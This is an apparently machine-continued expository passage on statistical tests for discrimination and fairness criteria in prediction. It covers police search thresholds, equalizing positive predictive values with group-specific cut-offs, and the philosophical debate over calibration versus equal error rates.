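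Considering search rates alongside hit rates does not always show whether there is discrimination. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) presents two scenarios that produce identical statistics for imaginary "red" and "blue" drivers.

| | Red drivers | Blue drivers |
|---|---|---|
| **Search rate, both scenarios** | 71% | 64% |
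| **Hit rate, both scenarios** | 39% | 44% |
| **Threshold, first scenario** | 30% | 35% |
| **Threshold, second scenario** | 30% | 25% |

Officers discriminate against red drivers in the first scenario and against blue drivers in the second. In both, they search red drivers more often and with less success, which looks like discrimination against red drivers. In the second scenario, officers hold blue drivers to a harsher standard, but they can more easily tell which of them are guilty. They can therefore leave more low-risk blue drivers alone, and their searches of blue drivers succeed more often.

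Under some conditions, the average hit rate equals the marginal one. In Knowles, Persico and Todd's 2001 model, drivers weigh the benefit of carrying contraband against the risk of a search, and officers weigh the value of a find against the cost of searching. If one kind of driver were more likely to carry contraband, officers would search that kind more, and some of those drivers would stop carrying it. In equilibrium, every kind of driver whom officers search has the same chance of carrying contraband, so the hit rate equals the threshold. Simoiu and colleagues cite the objection that this requires every driver to know exactly how likely a search is.

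### Estimating the thresholds in North Carolina

Simoiu and colleagues developed a threshold test, which tries to estimate the standard of suspicion directly. They assume that each stopped driver has some probability of carrying contraband and that officers search everyone whose probability is above a threshold, which can differ by race and police department. They also assume that the probabilities within each racial group in each department follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve described by its average and spread.

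That leaves three unknowns for each group in each department (the average, the spread and the threshold) but only two observed numbers, the search rate and the hit rate. To make up the difference, the model assumes that each distribution can be built from one set of effects for race, shared across departments, and another for the department. With four groups and 100 departments, there are then 606 unknowns and 800 observed rates.

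They applied the test to 4.5 million stops by North Carolina's 100 largest local police departments between 2009 and 2014.

| Drivers | Search rate | Hit rate | Estimated threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% |

The hit rate for Black drivers was only 3 percentage points below the rate for white drivers, but the estimated threshold for Black drivers was less than half as high. The gap in hit rates between Asian and white drivers was twice as large, but their estimated thresholds were about the same. So the hit-rate gap was a poor guide to whether there was a double standard and how large it was.

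In Raleigh the outcome test and the threshold test suggested bias in opposite directions. Searches found contraband on 16% of Black drivers and 13% of white drivers, which suggests bias against white drivers. But the estimated search thresholds were 6% for Black drivers and 9% for white drivers, which suggests bias against Black drivers. Simoiu and colleagues suggest that more of the stopped Black drivers had contraband in plain view. Searches prompted by an officer seeing suspected contraband were three times as likely in stops of Black drivers as in stops of white drivers, and across the state such searches succeeded 52% of the time. A few of these searches could have raised the average hit rate for Black drivers and hidden many others made on weak suspicion. This explanation is plausible, but nobody observed the thresholds directly.

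The statewide result held up in several checks. Officers may legally search some drivers, such as those on probation, without "probable cause". When Simoiu and colleagues kept only searches that required probable cause and excluded those probably made because of probation, the thresholds rose to 40% for white drivers, 21% for Hispanic drivers and 8% for Black drivers. They also ran the test with the day of the week in place of race. The day should make little difference, and the thresholds were similar for every day.

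The records do not include the suspected crime, so they cannot be used to check whether officers suspected more serious crimes when they searched Black and Hispanic drivers. An officer might reasonably require a smaller chance of finding a gun than of finding marijuana before searching. This threshold could also vary within a department if searches take less effort in heavily policed neighbourhoods.

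The Stanford Open Policing Project's *Research, journalism, and commentary* lists a 2020 analysis of nearly 100 million traffic stops across the country. Only 14 of the agencies had records good enough to analyze searches. In the eight state patrols among them, the hit rates for white and Black drivers were close, at 32.0% and 29.4%, but the estimated search thresholds were 20.9% and 16.0%. In the six city departments, the thresholds were 10.0% for white drivers, 5.0% for Black drivers and 4.6% for Hispanic drivers.

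### The robust outcome test

In *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination*, Gaebler and Goel (2025) criticise the threshold test for depending on the exact form of its model. Their alternative uses only search rates and hit rates. It indicates discrimination against a group if officers search its members at a higher rate but find contraband in a smaller share of those searches. The result is inconclusive if the group's rates are both higher or both lower.

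The test is correct under a condition called the monotone likelihood ratio property. Among the people police stop, group A's share at each level of risk must either never fall or never rise as the chance of carrying contraband increases. The condition fails if, for example, group A is overrepresented among both the people least likely to carry contraband and those most likely to.

If the condition holds and officers use one threshold, the group with the higher base rate has a search rate and a hit rate at least as high as the other group's. Now suppose officers search group A more often than group B but with less success. There are two possibilities:

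- If A has the lower base rate, officers using the same threshold, or a stricter one for A, would not search A more often.
- If A has the higher base rate, officers using the same threshold, or a stricter one for A, would not have a lower hit rate in A.

Either way, A's threshold must be lower. The auditor does not need to know which group has the higher base rate.

Gaebler and Goel used estimated risks to check the condition for loan applications, bail decisions, police searches of pedestrians and law school admissions. It held approximately in all four. They then simulated decisions with many combinations of thresholds. When the robust test was conclusive, it was nearly always right, whereas the ordinary outcome test often indicated discrimination against the group that was actually favoured. The robust test was often inconclusive when base rates were far apart, as in law school admissions,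 because the group with the higher base rate tends to be higher on both measures even with a moderate double standard.

Gaebler and Goel also applied the new test to 2.8 million stops by 56 California law enforcement agencies in 2022. It indicated discrimination against Black people in 33 agencies and against Hispanic people in 32. Nearly all the other results were inconclusive. The ordinary outcome test would have suggested that about a third of the agencies discriminated against white people compared with Black people. Gaebler and Goel consider that implausible because it conflicts with earlier research. The simulations are a better reason to prefer the new test, because a result can conflict with earlier research and still be correct.

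### When the robust test can fail

The California records lack the details needed to check the condition, so the result depends on the condition holding approximately, as it did in the pedestrian data. In the second scenario with red and blue drivers, the condition failed because officers could judge blue drivers more accurately, and the robust test would have identified the wrong group as the victims of discrimination. Gaebler and Goel's *Supporting Information for A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* gives a similar example from lending, in which a single threshold produces fewer loans and a higher repayment rate for the group whose risk is easier to judge.

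*Bias at the Borderline* (2026), which applies the robust test to peer review, checks for this problem by comparing how much reviewers' scores vary in each group among similarly rated papers. For groups defined by prestige, the ratio of the variances was 1.01. By the study's index, the ratio would have had to reach about 15 to put the verdict in doubt. That is reassuring, but the index is a rule of thumb and does not follow from the theorem.

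Bias in stops can also hide bias in searches. Suppose officers search 100 of the 1,000 drivers they stop in a group, a search rate of 10%. If they also stop another 1,000 drivers from the group for no good reason and search none of them, the search rate falls to 5%. The group has been treated worse, but the lower search rate makes its treatment look more lenient, and a test that had found discrimination could become inconclusive. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated*, warn that relying on stop records in this way can lead to drastic underestimates of discrimination.

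Other criticisms apply even if the auditor can identify the marginal cases. Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy (2020), in *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making*, show that an outcome test's validity depends on how closely decisions are tied to the outcome the auditor measures. For instance, an officer who cares about the type of contraband does not decide whom to search solely on the chance of finding some.

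Lee, Pai and Vohra (2021), in *Outcome Tests for Policies*, consider a police force that announces a search policy to which drivers respond. If searches deter one group more than another, a force that wants only to reduce smuggling may set a different threshold of suspicion for each group. Marginal hit rates will then differ even though the force is not hostile to either group. Unequal thresholds are therefore weaker evidence of prejudice, but this does not make the policy fair, since officers would still treat two equally suspicious drivers differently because of their group.

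### What this means for a gap in PPV

An auditor of a scoring tool has an advantage over researchers who study police searches, because the auditor knows the cut-off and can identify the people just above it. Suppose a tool flags everyone who scores at least 0.30. Among people who score between 0.30 and 0.35, 32% have the property in group A and 15% in group B. The tool overstates the risk of borderline people in B, so the single cut-off flags them at a lower actual risk than borderline people in A. Gaebler and Goel count this as a double standard even if nobody intended it.

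If borderline people have the property equally often in both groups, a PPV gap probably comes from people further above the cut-off. The calibrated score whose flags were correct 90% of the time in one group and 60% in the other had this kind of gap. Such a gap is not evidence of a double standard, but the flags are still less reliable for one group.

If an auditor has only totals, comparing each group's share flagged with its PPV can help. The UK model for benefit advances flagged claimants aged 55 to 65 more often than those aged 35 to 44, and its flags on the older group were less likely to be correct. Unless the model predicts risk much better for one age group, this suggests that it applies a lower threshold to older claimants. The model flagged couples less often than single claimants, and its flags on couples were also less likely to be correct. The same threshold for both groups could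 produce that pattern if fraud is rarer among couples, so the lower PPV is inconclusive. COMPAS flagged Black defendants more often than white defendants, and its flags on Black defendants were slightly more likely to be correct, which is also inconclusive.

Detailed records of individuals can resolve some of these cases. In *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026) studied 2.2 million pedestrian stops in New York between 2008 and 2011. They used stops from the first two years to build a model that estimated each person's risk of carrying a weapon. In the next two years, officers were about 15 percentage points more likely to frisk Black and Hispanic people than white people with the same estimated risk.

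A standard analysis that adjusted for everything in the records found a gap of only 3 to 4 points. It treated factors such as "furtive movements" as legitimate reasons for a frisk, although they predicted weapons poorly and correlated with race. Jung and colleagues had to estimate risk from people officers had frisked, so they tested how much errors in those estimates could change the result. The gap was still at least 7.5 points when they allowed errors as large as those caused by deleting 20 important items from the records.

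Another approach compares how often officers search the same driver when they record the driver's race differently. *Testing for racial bias using inconsistent perceptions of race* uses 157,755 stops of 54,170 drivers in Arizona, Colorado and Texas whom officers recorded as Hispanic at one stop and white at another. Comparing each driver's chance of a search under the two labels avoids the main weakness of hit rates, because both groups contain the same drivers. The circumstances of the stops can still differ, and the method works only for people whose race officers perceive inconsistently.

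## How can a system be given equal predictive values, and at what cost?

An organisation that wants equal predictive values usually starts with a model developed only for accuracy, which is often close to calibrated within groups. To get equal predictive values from calibrated scores, the organisation has to choose cut-offs for each group, and this can have strange results for the people being judged.

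### What ordinary training achieves

Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, proved that a score with nearly the best possible accuracy must also be nearly calibrated within groups. This is because correcting miscalibration improves accuracy. If only 30% of the people in group B who score 0.40 have the property, for example, their scores can be lowered to 0.30. A score with little room for improvement therefore can't be far wrong about many people in any large group.

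To make this precise, measure a score's error by the average squared difference between the score and the true outcome (1 or 0). The excess error is the amount by which this exceeds the error of the best score that uses both the available data and group membership. The calibration gap is the average distance between a person's score and the actual rate of the property among members of their group with that score. Then

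calibration gap ≤ 4 × √(excess error).

The gap can be up to 4 percentage points when the excess error is 0.0001, and up to 40 when it is 0.01. The guarantee is weaker for small groups. For a group that makes up 1% of the population, the gap can reach 20 points even when the excess error is 0.0001.

The benchmark uses group membership, so a model without that information may fall short of it however much data it has. Suppose people with identical records have a 60% chance of repaying a loan in group A and a 40% chance in group B, and half of them belong to each group. A model that can't tell the groups apart gives them all a score of 0.50, which is 10 percentage points too low for group A and 10 too high for group B. The result therefore holds only if the model can roughly infer group from the other data, or if group makes no difference once those data are known. It also requires a flexible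 enough model and enough training examples.

Liu and colleagues tested this on census records of 48,842 people, using a simple model to predict whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. Leaving out gender and race made the score only slightly less calibrated. As the training sample grew, the calibration gap for race shrank towards zero. The groups' average scores still differed among people with the same outcome, and that gap did not shrink towards zero, as expected from the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues.

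Even after a score is calibrated, the cut-off still needs attention, because a perfectly calibrated score can have very unequal PPVs. In the earlier example, flags from such a score were correct 90% of the time in one group and 60% in the other.

### Why PPV is harder to optimise than an error rate

The denominator of a group's TPR is the number of people in the group who have the property, which stays the same whatever the system does. The denominator of its PPV is the number of people the system flags, which changes with every adjustment. One consequence is that a mixture of two fair rules can be unfair:

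| | Correct flags in A | Correct flags in B |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule 1** | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| **Rule 2** | 200 of 400 | 50 of 100 |
| **Coin toss for each person between the rules (average)** | 145 of 250 | 70 of 100 |

Rule 1 has a PPV of 90% in both groups, and Rule 2 has a PPV of 50% in both. But the mixture has a PPV of 58% in A and 70% in B, because Rule 2 flags many more people in A. This can't happen with error rates, because if each of two rules has the same TPR in both groups, so does any mixture of them.

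This makes it harder to train a model through small improvements. For equal error rates, *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (Xu, 2026) adds a penalty calculated directly from counts in the training sample, which substantially reduced violations on several standard datasets. Zeng and colleagues avoid such a penalty for PPV because training might get stuck at a poor solution that no small change improves.

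One way around the problem is to fix the target PPV first, which sets the ratio of TPR to FPR in each group, as with Tool 2's ratios of 4 and 16. In *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, Jiang and Dobriban (2025) use this kind of simplification to find the best rule for each target and then compare the targets. Their method can also keep several fairness measures within chosen tolerances at once.

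### Matching PPVs with group-specific cut-offs

Zeng and colleagues developed a method called FairBayes-DPP, which leaves the trained model alone and changes only the cut-offs. Suppose a false positive costs c and a false negative costs 1 − c. With no fairness requirement, the cheapest rule flags everyone whose probability of having the property is above c. The method then has four steps:

1. Train an ordinary model to estimate each person's probability of having the property, using group membership as well as the other data.
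2. Check that, with a cut-off of c, every group's PPV is at least as high as the highest base rate in any group. If this condition fails, the method gives a warning.
3. Choose a cut-off for one group, calculate its PPV, and find the cut-off in each other group that gives the same PPV. The search is quick because, with accurate probabilities, raising a cut-off never lowers the PPV.
4. Repeat this for many cut-offs in the first group, and keep the combination whose mistakes cost least.

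Zeng and colleagues proved that, when the condition holds, the equal-PPV rule with the smallest weighted error has this form, with one cut-off per group and the people with the highest probabilities flagged first. The condition holds if no group's base rate is above c, as in groups A and B with a cut-off of 0.5.

FairBayes-DPP was first tested on simulated data, where the true probabilities could be calculated. When the two groups had base rates of 60% and 20%, the most accurate rule had a gap in positive predictive value of 11.3 percentage points. FairBayes-DPP reduced the measured gap to 3.8 points, while accuracy fell from 78.1% to 77.8%. The remaining gap may be mostly noise, because the test samples showed gaps of almost 5 points even when the base rates were equal and the true gap was zero. The method was less reliable when one group was very small, because the model could not estimate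 that group's probabilities well.

On the census income data and ProPublica's COMPAS data, the method gave smaller PPV gaps than ordinary training over 100 repetitions, with almost the same accuracy. The differences were too consistent to be chance. But the training, validation and test samples contained 70%, 50% and 30% of the data, so some people must have appeared in more than one sample, and the method might do worse on people it had not seen in training or validation.

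The largest test used CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces. The models predicted features such as "smiling" or "wearing earrings", and the groups were men and women. One feature, "young", failed the condition. Among the other 26, the average PPV gap fell from 8.3 to 4.1 points, and accuracy fell by more than half a point for only two. The gap shrank for 21 features and grew for 5, all of which had started with gaps below 7 points. Correcting a small gap can therefore make it worse, as Narla also found with other measures.

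### When the best applicants are rejected

Baumann, Hannák and Heitz (2022) also found, in *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, that if the target PPV is below a group's base rate, the most profitable rule selects that group's least promising members. The condition in step 2 guards against this.

Suppose a lender gains $700 from each repaid loan and loses $300 on each default, so it profits on average from anyone with more than a 30% chance of repaying. It has these applicants:

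| Chance of repaying | Large group | Small group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 | 10 |
| 40% | 100 | 10 |
| 60% | 100 | 10 |
| 80% | 0 | 10 |
| 100% | 0 | 10 |
| **Base rate** | **40%** | **60%** |

With no fairness requirement, the lender approves everyone with at least a 40% chance of repaying. Its expected profit is $56,000, and the PPV, here the share of borrowers who repay, is 50% in the large group and 70% in the small one.

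Now suppose a regulator requires equal PPVs. The lender could aim for 60% by approving only the best 100 applicants in the large group and everyone in the small group, for a profit of $45,000. Or it could aim for 50% and keep all 200 of its loans to the large group. The borrowers it approves in the small group would then need an average chance of repaying of 50%, which is below that group's average. At that PPV each loan earns $200 on average, so the lender would make as many loans as possible by approving the applicants least likely to repay first, starting with those who have a 20% chance. It can approve 40 of the 50 this way, and it rejects the ten who are certain to repay.

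The lender's profit is then $48,000, the most it can earn with equal PPVs. If the regulator also banned lenders from passing over better applicants in the same group, the lender would choose the 60% target and earn $3,000 less.

Rejecting only the best applicants is an extreme case of within-group unfairness, which is selecting someone over a member of the same group who is more likely to have the property. Some within-group unfairness is unavoidable when the PPV is below the base rate. Choosing people at random gives a PPV equal to the base rate on average, so a lower PPV requires favoring weaker applicants.

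Baumann and colleagues found the same thing in the third of their simulated populations, using the same ratio of gains to losses. The smaller group was a tenth the size of the larger one, and the base rates were 60% in the smaller group and 39% in the larger. With a single cut-off of 0.30, the PPVs were 63% in the smaller group and 51% in the larger. The most profitable rule with equal PPVs approved people in the larger group with at least a 37% chance of repaying, and people in the smaller group with at most an 84% chance. The PPV was then 56% in both groups, and the lender turned away roughly the 12% of the smaller group who were most likely to repay.

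The groups' relative sizes matter because the lender sacrifices profit in the group where it has fewer customers. If the small group in the loan example were ten times as large, the lender would make more profit with the 60% target and would approve everyone in that group. The condition in FairBayes-DPP would still fail, so its failure shows only that the best applicants may lose out.

### Which way do the cut-offs move?

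Even when a lender approves the applicants most likely to repay in each group first, equal PPVs can mean a higher standard for the disadvantaged group. The second population that Baumann and colleagues simulated differs from the third only in that its groups are equally large. The next table gives the most profitable cut-offs for this population under three requirements, and the share of each group that would get loans. The lower-base-rate group has a base rate of 39%.

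| Requirement | Cut-off, lower-base-rate group | Cut-off, higher-base-rate group | Approved, lower | Approved, higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.30 | 65% | 92% |
| Equal PPV | 0.44 | 0.08 | 41% | almost 100% |
| Equal TPR | 0.22 | 0.39 | 78% | 84% |

Equalizing PPVs moves the cut-offs in the opposite direction from equalizing TPRs. With a single cut-off, the higher-base-rate group has more people far above it, so its approved members are more likely to repay. The lender can equalize PPVs by raising the cut-off for the lower-base-rate group, lowering it for the higher-base-rate group, or both. But the higher-base-rate group also has the higher TPR, 97% compared with 84%, so equalizing TPRs requires a lower cut-off for the lower-base-rate group than for the other. In this population, the cut-offs that equalize TPRs also bring the FPRs within two percentage points of each other,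 so they nearly satisfy error-rate balance.

A group with a lower base rate does not always face a higher cut-off. In the first simulated population, the two groups' base rates were 58% and 60%. A single cut-off gave the 58% group a slightly higher PPV because its members' chances were more spread out, so equalizing the PPVs required a lower cut-off for that group (0.27) than for the other (0.33).

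When being flagged is a burden, equalizing PPVs hurts the group with the higher base rate. Baumann and colleagues trained a model on ProPublica's data, in which 49% of non-white and 40% of white defendants reoffended. In one scenario, they treated releasing someone who reoffends as ten times as bad as detaining someone needlessly. The best single cut-off for detention is then 0.15, which gives a PPV of 50% for non-white and 42% for white defendants. Equalizing the PPVs lowers the cut-off to 0.05 for non-white defendants, so that nearly all of them are detained, and raises it to 0.27 for white defendants.

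Group-specific cut-offs can also be illegal. US law distinguishes disparate treatment, which concerns how someone makes a decision, from disparate impact, which concerns the decision's results (Tang, Zhang and Zhang, 2023, *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning*). The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers from using different cut-off scores on employment tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

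### Equal PPV and equal NPV together

A cut-off is a single number, so a designer who uses it to reach a target PPV can't also choose the NPV. Suppose a cut-off in group B gives the same results as Tool 2, with a PPV of 80% and a false omission rate of 5%. In group A, the cut-off with a PPV of 80% might flag 615 people, 492 of them correctly, and miss 8 people among the 385 it leaves unflagged, which is a false omission rate of 2%.

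To match group B, the system has to make group A's unflagged label less reliable. It can do this by unflagging 15 people, 12 of whom have the property, which produces Tool 2's table for group A. It can't choose the 15 flagged people with the lowest scores, because the PPV would rise above 80%. It has to choose people with a mixture of scores, for example by lottery, so some of them will have higher scores than people who stay flagged.

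Baumann and colleagues slightly overstate their conclusion that the best rule with equal PPV and equal NPV causes within-group unfairness in every group except the one whose cut-off sets the standard. They note that two groups' cut-offs can give the same PPV and NPV at one PPV, but treat this as an exceptional case. If scores in both groups cover the whole range from 0 to 1, as they assume, such a point always exists when the base rates differ. At a PPV just above the higher base rate, the group with the higher base rate has the lower false omission rate. As the PPV approaches 100%, that group has the higher false omission rate, so the two groups' rates must be equal somewhere in between.

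In their second population, cut-offs of 0.56 and 0.44 give both groups a PPV and an NPV of about 68%. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, no other rule with equal predictive values does better, and nobody is passed over for a member of the same group with a lower probability of the outcome. If one kind of mistake is worse than the other, the best rule may still need a lottery. With three or more groups, it would be a coincidence if cut-offs alone could give every group the same PPV and NPV.

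Real scores often have only a few possible values, like the ten levels of COMPAS, so cut-offs alone may not equalize predictive values exactly. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (Benger and Ligett, 2026) solves this case exactly. For any share of a group flagged, PPV and NPV are highest when the system flags people from the highest score down and uses a lottery among those at the last score reached. More randomness lowers both values. These results determine the full set of PPV and NPV pairs that each group's scores allow. The method finds the pairs available in every group and chooses the best of them. It needs only calibrated scores and group membership, and unlike deferral, it gives everyone a decision.

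Sometimes no pair of PPV and NPV values is achievable in every group. For a useful system, the common PPV must be above every group's base rate but can't be above any group's highest score. In the loan example, the small group's base rate and the large group's highest score are both 60%, so no rule can equalize both PPV and NPV.

A rule with equal predictive values generally cannot also have equal error rates, but the same method can search for the one whose error rates are closest to equal. Benger and Ligett report that this rule often performs almost as well as the best one.

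## Which measure should give way?

A designer who cannot give a system both equal predictive values and equal error rates has to decide which to give up. Philosophers and lawyers have argued about this choice since the COMPAS dispute. Some hold that fairness requires calibration and that unequal error rates are not unfair in themselves. Others put equal error rates first, or redefine both standards to make them compatible. Still others think neither standard measures fairness, because what matters is how decisions affect people's lives.

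### Long's case against equal false positive rates

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues that a gap in false positive rates is not a kind of unfairness at all. He begins with the choice of a cut-off. Anyone who acts without knowing the true outcome risks a false positive or a false negative, and the best cut-off depends on how bad each would be. If correct decisions cost nothing, it is

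cut-off = cost of a false positive / (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative).

If detaining someone needlessly is four times as bad as releasing someone who reoffends, judges should detain only people with at least an 80% chance of reoffending. Long holds that a fair procedure gives everyone's interests their proper weight, so it uses the same cut-off for everyone unless mistakes do more harm to one group. For example, detention may be worse for Black defendants and their communities, which could justify a higher cut-off for them whatever the base rates are.

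This is also why Long requires calibration. If a score overstates the risk of one group's members, a single cut-off becomes a double standard.

Long thinks a gap in false positive rates is different. His example is a teacher who grades two sections of a class. In Section 1, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B. In Section 2, 10 deserve an A and 20 deserve a B. The teacher gives 10 Bs in Section 1, of which 2 are wrong, and 20 Bs in Section 2, of which 4 are wrong. A B is therefore correct 80% of the time in both sections. But among students who deserved an A, 10% got a B in Section 1 and 40% did in Section 2.

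Filbert, who was wrongly given a B in Section 2, complains that he would have been safer in Section 1. Long answers that a B had a 20% chance of being wrong in either section. Filbert can object to the mistake, but he has no reason to wish he had been in the other section, so he can't complain that the teacher was unfair to Section 2.

The grades in this example are not fully calibrated, because an A is correct for 18 of 20 papers in Section 1 but only 6 of 10 in Section 2. Making an A correct 90% of the time in Section 2 as well would widen the gap, because the teacher would have to give about 24 Bs there, and nearly half the students who deserved an A would get a B.

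Long's answer also depends on the teacher ignoring which section a paper comes from. If she ignores it, Filbert's paper would get the same grade in either section. But suppose she knows that most papers in Section 2 deserve a B and uses this to decide borderline cases. A paper whose features are equally common among A and B papers has a one in three chance of deserving a B in Section 1 and a two in three chance in Section 2, so she would give it an A in Section 1 and a B in Section 2. The student who wrote it would have a good reason to prefer Section 1, even though the teacher's estimates are accurate in both sections.

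Many people feel that everyone who would not reoffend should face the same chance of detention. Long suggests that this intuition comes from lotteries. If 150 people are known to qualify for a trip with 120 places, each should have the same one in five chance of missing out. But judges do not know who will reoffend, so they can usually equalize the chance of detention only by treating people differently even when their estimated risk of reoffending is the same.

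### Hedden's coins

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, defends calibration with an imaginary case in which nothing unfair happens. Each person receives a random coin, labelled with its chance of landing heads, and then goes at random to room A or room B. A predictor uses the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the label is above 0.5. No other method could predict better, and this one ignores which room the person is in.

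Suppose the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicted heads** | 12 coins labelled 0.75, of which 9 land heads | 10 coins labelled 0.6, of which 6 land heads |
| **Predicted tails** | 8 coins labelled 0.125, of which 1 lands heads | 10 coins labelled 0.4, of which 4 land heads |

Half the coins land heads in each room, so the base rates are equal. Almost everything else differs.

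| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| **PPV** | 75% | 60% |
| **NPV** | 88% | 60% |
| **FPR** | 30% | 40% |
| **FNR** | 10% | 40% |
| **Share flagged** | 60% | 50% |
| **Average score if the coin lands heads** | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| **Average score if it lands tails** | 0.31 | 0.48 |

Hedden tests eleven criteria, and the predictor violates all of them except calibration within groups. Since the predictor is perfectly fair, he concludes that none of the other ten is necessary for fairness, though violating them may still be evidence of unfairness.

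Equal PPV and equal NPV are among the ten, so Hedden and Long are defending calibrated scores, not equal predictive values. Their reasoning does apply to labels when a decision-maker sees only the labels. Someone who bet on every prediction of heads would win 75% of the time in room A and 60% in room B, so the same label would justify different bets in the two rooms. Showing her the scores would solve this problem without making the PPVs equal.

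The coin example also shows a mistake in Long's argument. He states that with a calibrated score and a single cut-off, the group with the higher base rate must have the higher FPR. But if four more people with 0.75 coins join room A and three of their coins land heads, room A has the higher base rate (54%) and still has the lower FPR (36%).

Hedden acknowledges that race, unlike a room, influences how people behave and what their records contain. Random assignment could easily make two rooms of 20 people this different, but almost never two rooms of 20,000. A large gap between real groups therefore needs an explanation, which may involve injustice. His example shows that a gap does not prove unfairness, but an auditor still has to find its cause.

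Calibration can also conflict with ignoring group membership. Hedden imagines that the coins have no labels, and that every coin in room A has a 10% chance of landing heads and every coin in room B a 30% chance. A calibrated predictor then has to judge people by their room. Hedden is inclined to keep calibration and let the predictor use group membership, but Long's answer to Filbert is weakest in this situation.

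*Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* questions whether calibration is necessary either. In ordinary hiring, people do not usually treat a lack of calibration as unfair bias. Few would call an interviewer biased just because the interviewer's good ratings are slightly more reliable for local applicants than for foreign ones. The chapter finds no reason to hold algorithms to a different standard, and it allows for adjusting their results to reduce gaps in false positive rates.

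### Are people like coins?

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, reply that Hedden's example leaves out what makes real predictions morally troubling. Someone can learn a coin's bias by tossing that coin a thousand times, but COMPAS has to estimate a defendant's risk from what other people did, because nobody can release the same defendant that many times.

Viganò and colleagues compare two car insurers. One sets a driver's premium from her own driving record. The other uses the records of people of her age and sex, so she may pay more because of how strangers drive. They argue that the second method conflicts with a right to be treated as an individual. The right is not absolute. An emergency doctor, for example, may rely on statistics about other patients to save a life. But predictions based on other people need a justification, which may include ensuring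 that the harm from mistakes falls proportionately on different groups. Equal error rates might be one way to ensure this, and Hedden's coin example does not rule that out.

This is a modest reply, since Viganò and colleagues do not claim that equal error rates are required. Hedden also has a second version of his example, which weakens the reply. He takes any calibrated algorithm that predicts real behaviour, such as loan default, and assigns the people it scores to rooms at random. Even if the algorithm learned from other people's records, a gap in error rates between the rooms does not seem unfair. A defender of Viganò and colleagues could answer that random rooms are not groups with a history of disadvantage. But then error rates would matter because of that history, not because of where the probabilities come from.

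### Hellman's case for looking at errors

Hellman (2020) argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* that predictive values are relevant to what to believe, whereas fairness is usually about how to treat people. A doctor may be almost certain that a baby has not caught rabies from a bat, but still treat her because untreated rabies is fatal. A juror who is 75% sure that a man threw a punch should acquit him in a criminal trial but find him liable in a civil one. The evidence determines what the juror believes, but the right verdict also depends on how bad a mistake would be.

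Lower accuracy also doesn't always mean worse treatment. If an exam is less reliable for men because it gives some of them undeservedly high marks, men as a group have little reason to complain. Hellman thinks the direction of the mistakes matters more than their number. She illustrates this with a medical test given to 100 Greens and 100 Blues.

| | Greens | Blues |
|---|---|---|
| **Positive and sick** | 60 | 16 |
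| **Positive but healthy** | 20 | 5 |
| **Negative but sick** | 6 | 22 |
| **Negative and healthy** | 14 | 57 |

The predictive values are almost equal, with a PPV of 75% for Greens and 76% for Blues, and an NPV of 70% for Greens and 72% for Blues. But the test gives false alarms to 59% of healthy Greens and 8% of healthy Blues, and misses 9% of sick Greens and 58% of sick Blues. The ratio of FPR to FNR is 6.5 for Greens and 0.14 for Blues. If a parole tool had these figures, most of its mistakes about Greens would keep harmless people in prison, while most of its mistakes about Blues would release people who reoffend.

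Hellman thinks error rates deserve priority over predictive values, but she does not consider unequal ratios unfair in themselves. She treats them as a warning that the data may be biased or that the tool may be compounding an earlier injustice. She would prefer to make the tool more accurate, which may require using race. Housing instability, for example, might predict reoffending for white defendants but not for Black defendants. A model that included race as an input could count housing instability only for white defendants. Hellman argues that US constitutional law permits more use of race than developers assume.

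The philosopher David Gray Grant goes further by defending a revised version of equalized odds as a requirement of procedural fairness. The probabilities in his version are objective chances, which may differ from a decision-maker's estimates. Filbert has a better complaint on a view like this. Filbert's paper deserved an A whether or not the teacher could tell, and he can ask why papers like his had a worse chance of getting one in his section.

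Hellman's distinction between belief and action is sound, but predictive values are still relevant to fair treatment. The criminal standard of proof requires jurors to reach a certain level of confidence before they convict. Two defendants face the same standard only if that confidence reflects the same probability of guilt for both. If the evidence overstated guilt for one group, jurors would convict members of that group on weaker grounds, which affects how they are treated as well as what is believed about them.

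### Error rates under a single standard

Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel object that error rates depend on a group's mix of risks, even when a system applies one standard to everyone. As Hedden explains their view, a fair system should treat borderline cases the same in each group. Error rates are a poor guide to this because they also count people far from the borderline. Hit rates have the same problem, which is called infra-marginality.

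Needless arrests can also lower an FPR, just as needless stops lower a search rate. If police arrested another 800 people from group B who would never reoffend, and Tool 1 correctly left them unflagged, the tool's FPR in B would fall from 20% to 10%, but no one would be treated better.

Hellman's ratio has the same weakness. In Hedden's example, the ratio is 3 in room A and 1 in room B, though nobody has treated either room unfairly. Hellman uses the ratio only as a warning, so the example does not refute her, but it shows that some warnings will be false alarms.

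Baer, Gilbert and Wells (2019), in *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models*, agree with Corbett-Davies and Goel and call equalized odds misleading. They propose a modified criterion, "separation by signal". In the coin example, this would mean comparing people whose coins have the same bias, instead of people whose coins landed the same way. Hedden's predictor meets this criterion because it gives the same score to everyone with the same coin.

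This objection is strongest when the outcome is still uncertain at the time of the decision, as reoffending is, and weaker when the outcome is already a fact. An honest benefit claimant has already told the truth, so it is less convincing to tell her that she belongs with everyone whose claim looks equally suspicious. She can reasonably ask why honest people in her group are more likely to look suspicious, even if the office applies the same cut-off to everyone.

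### Comparing matched groups

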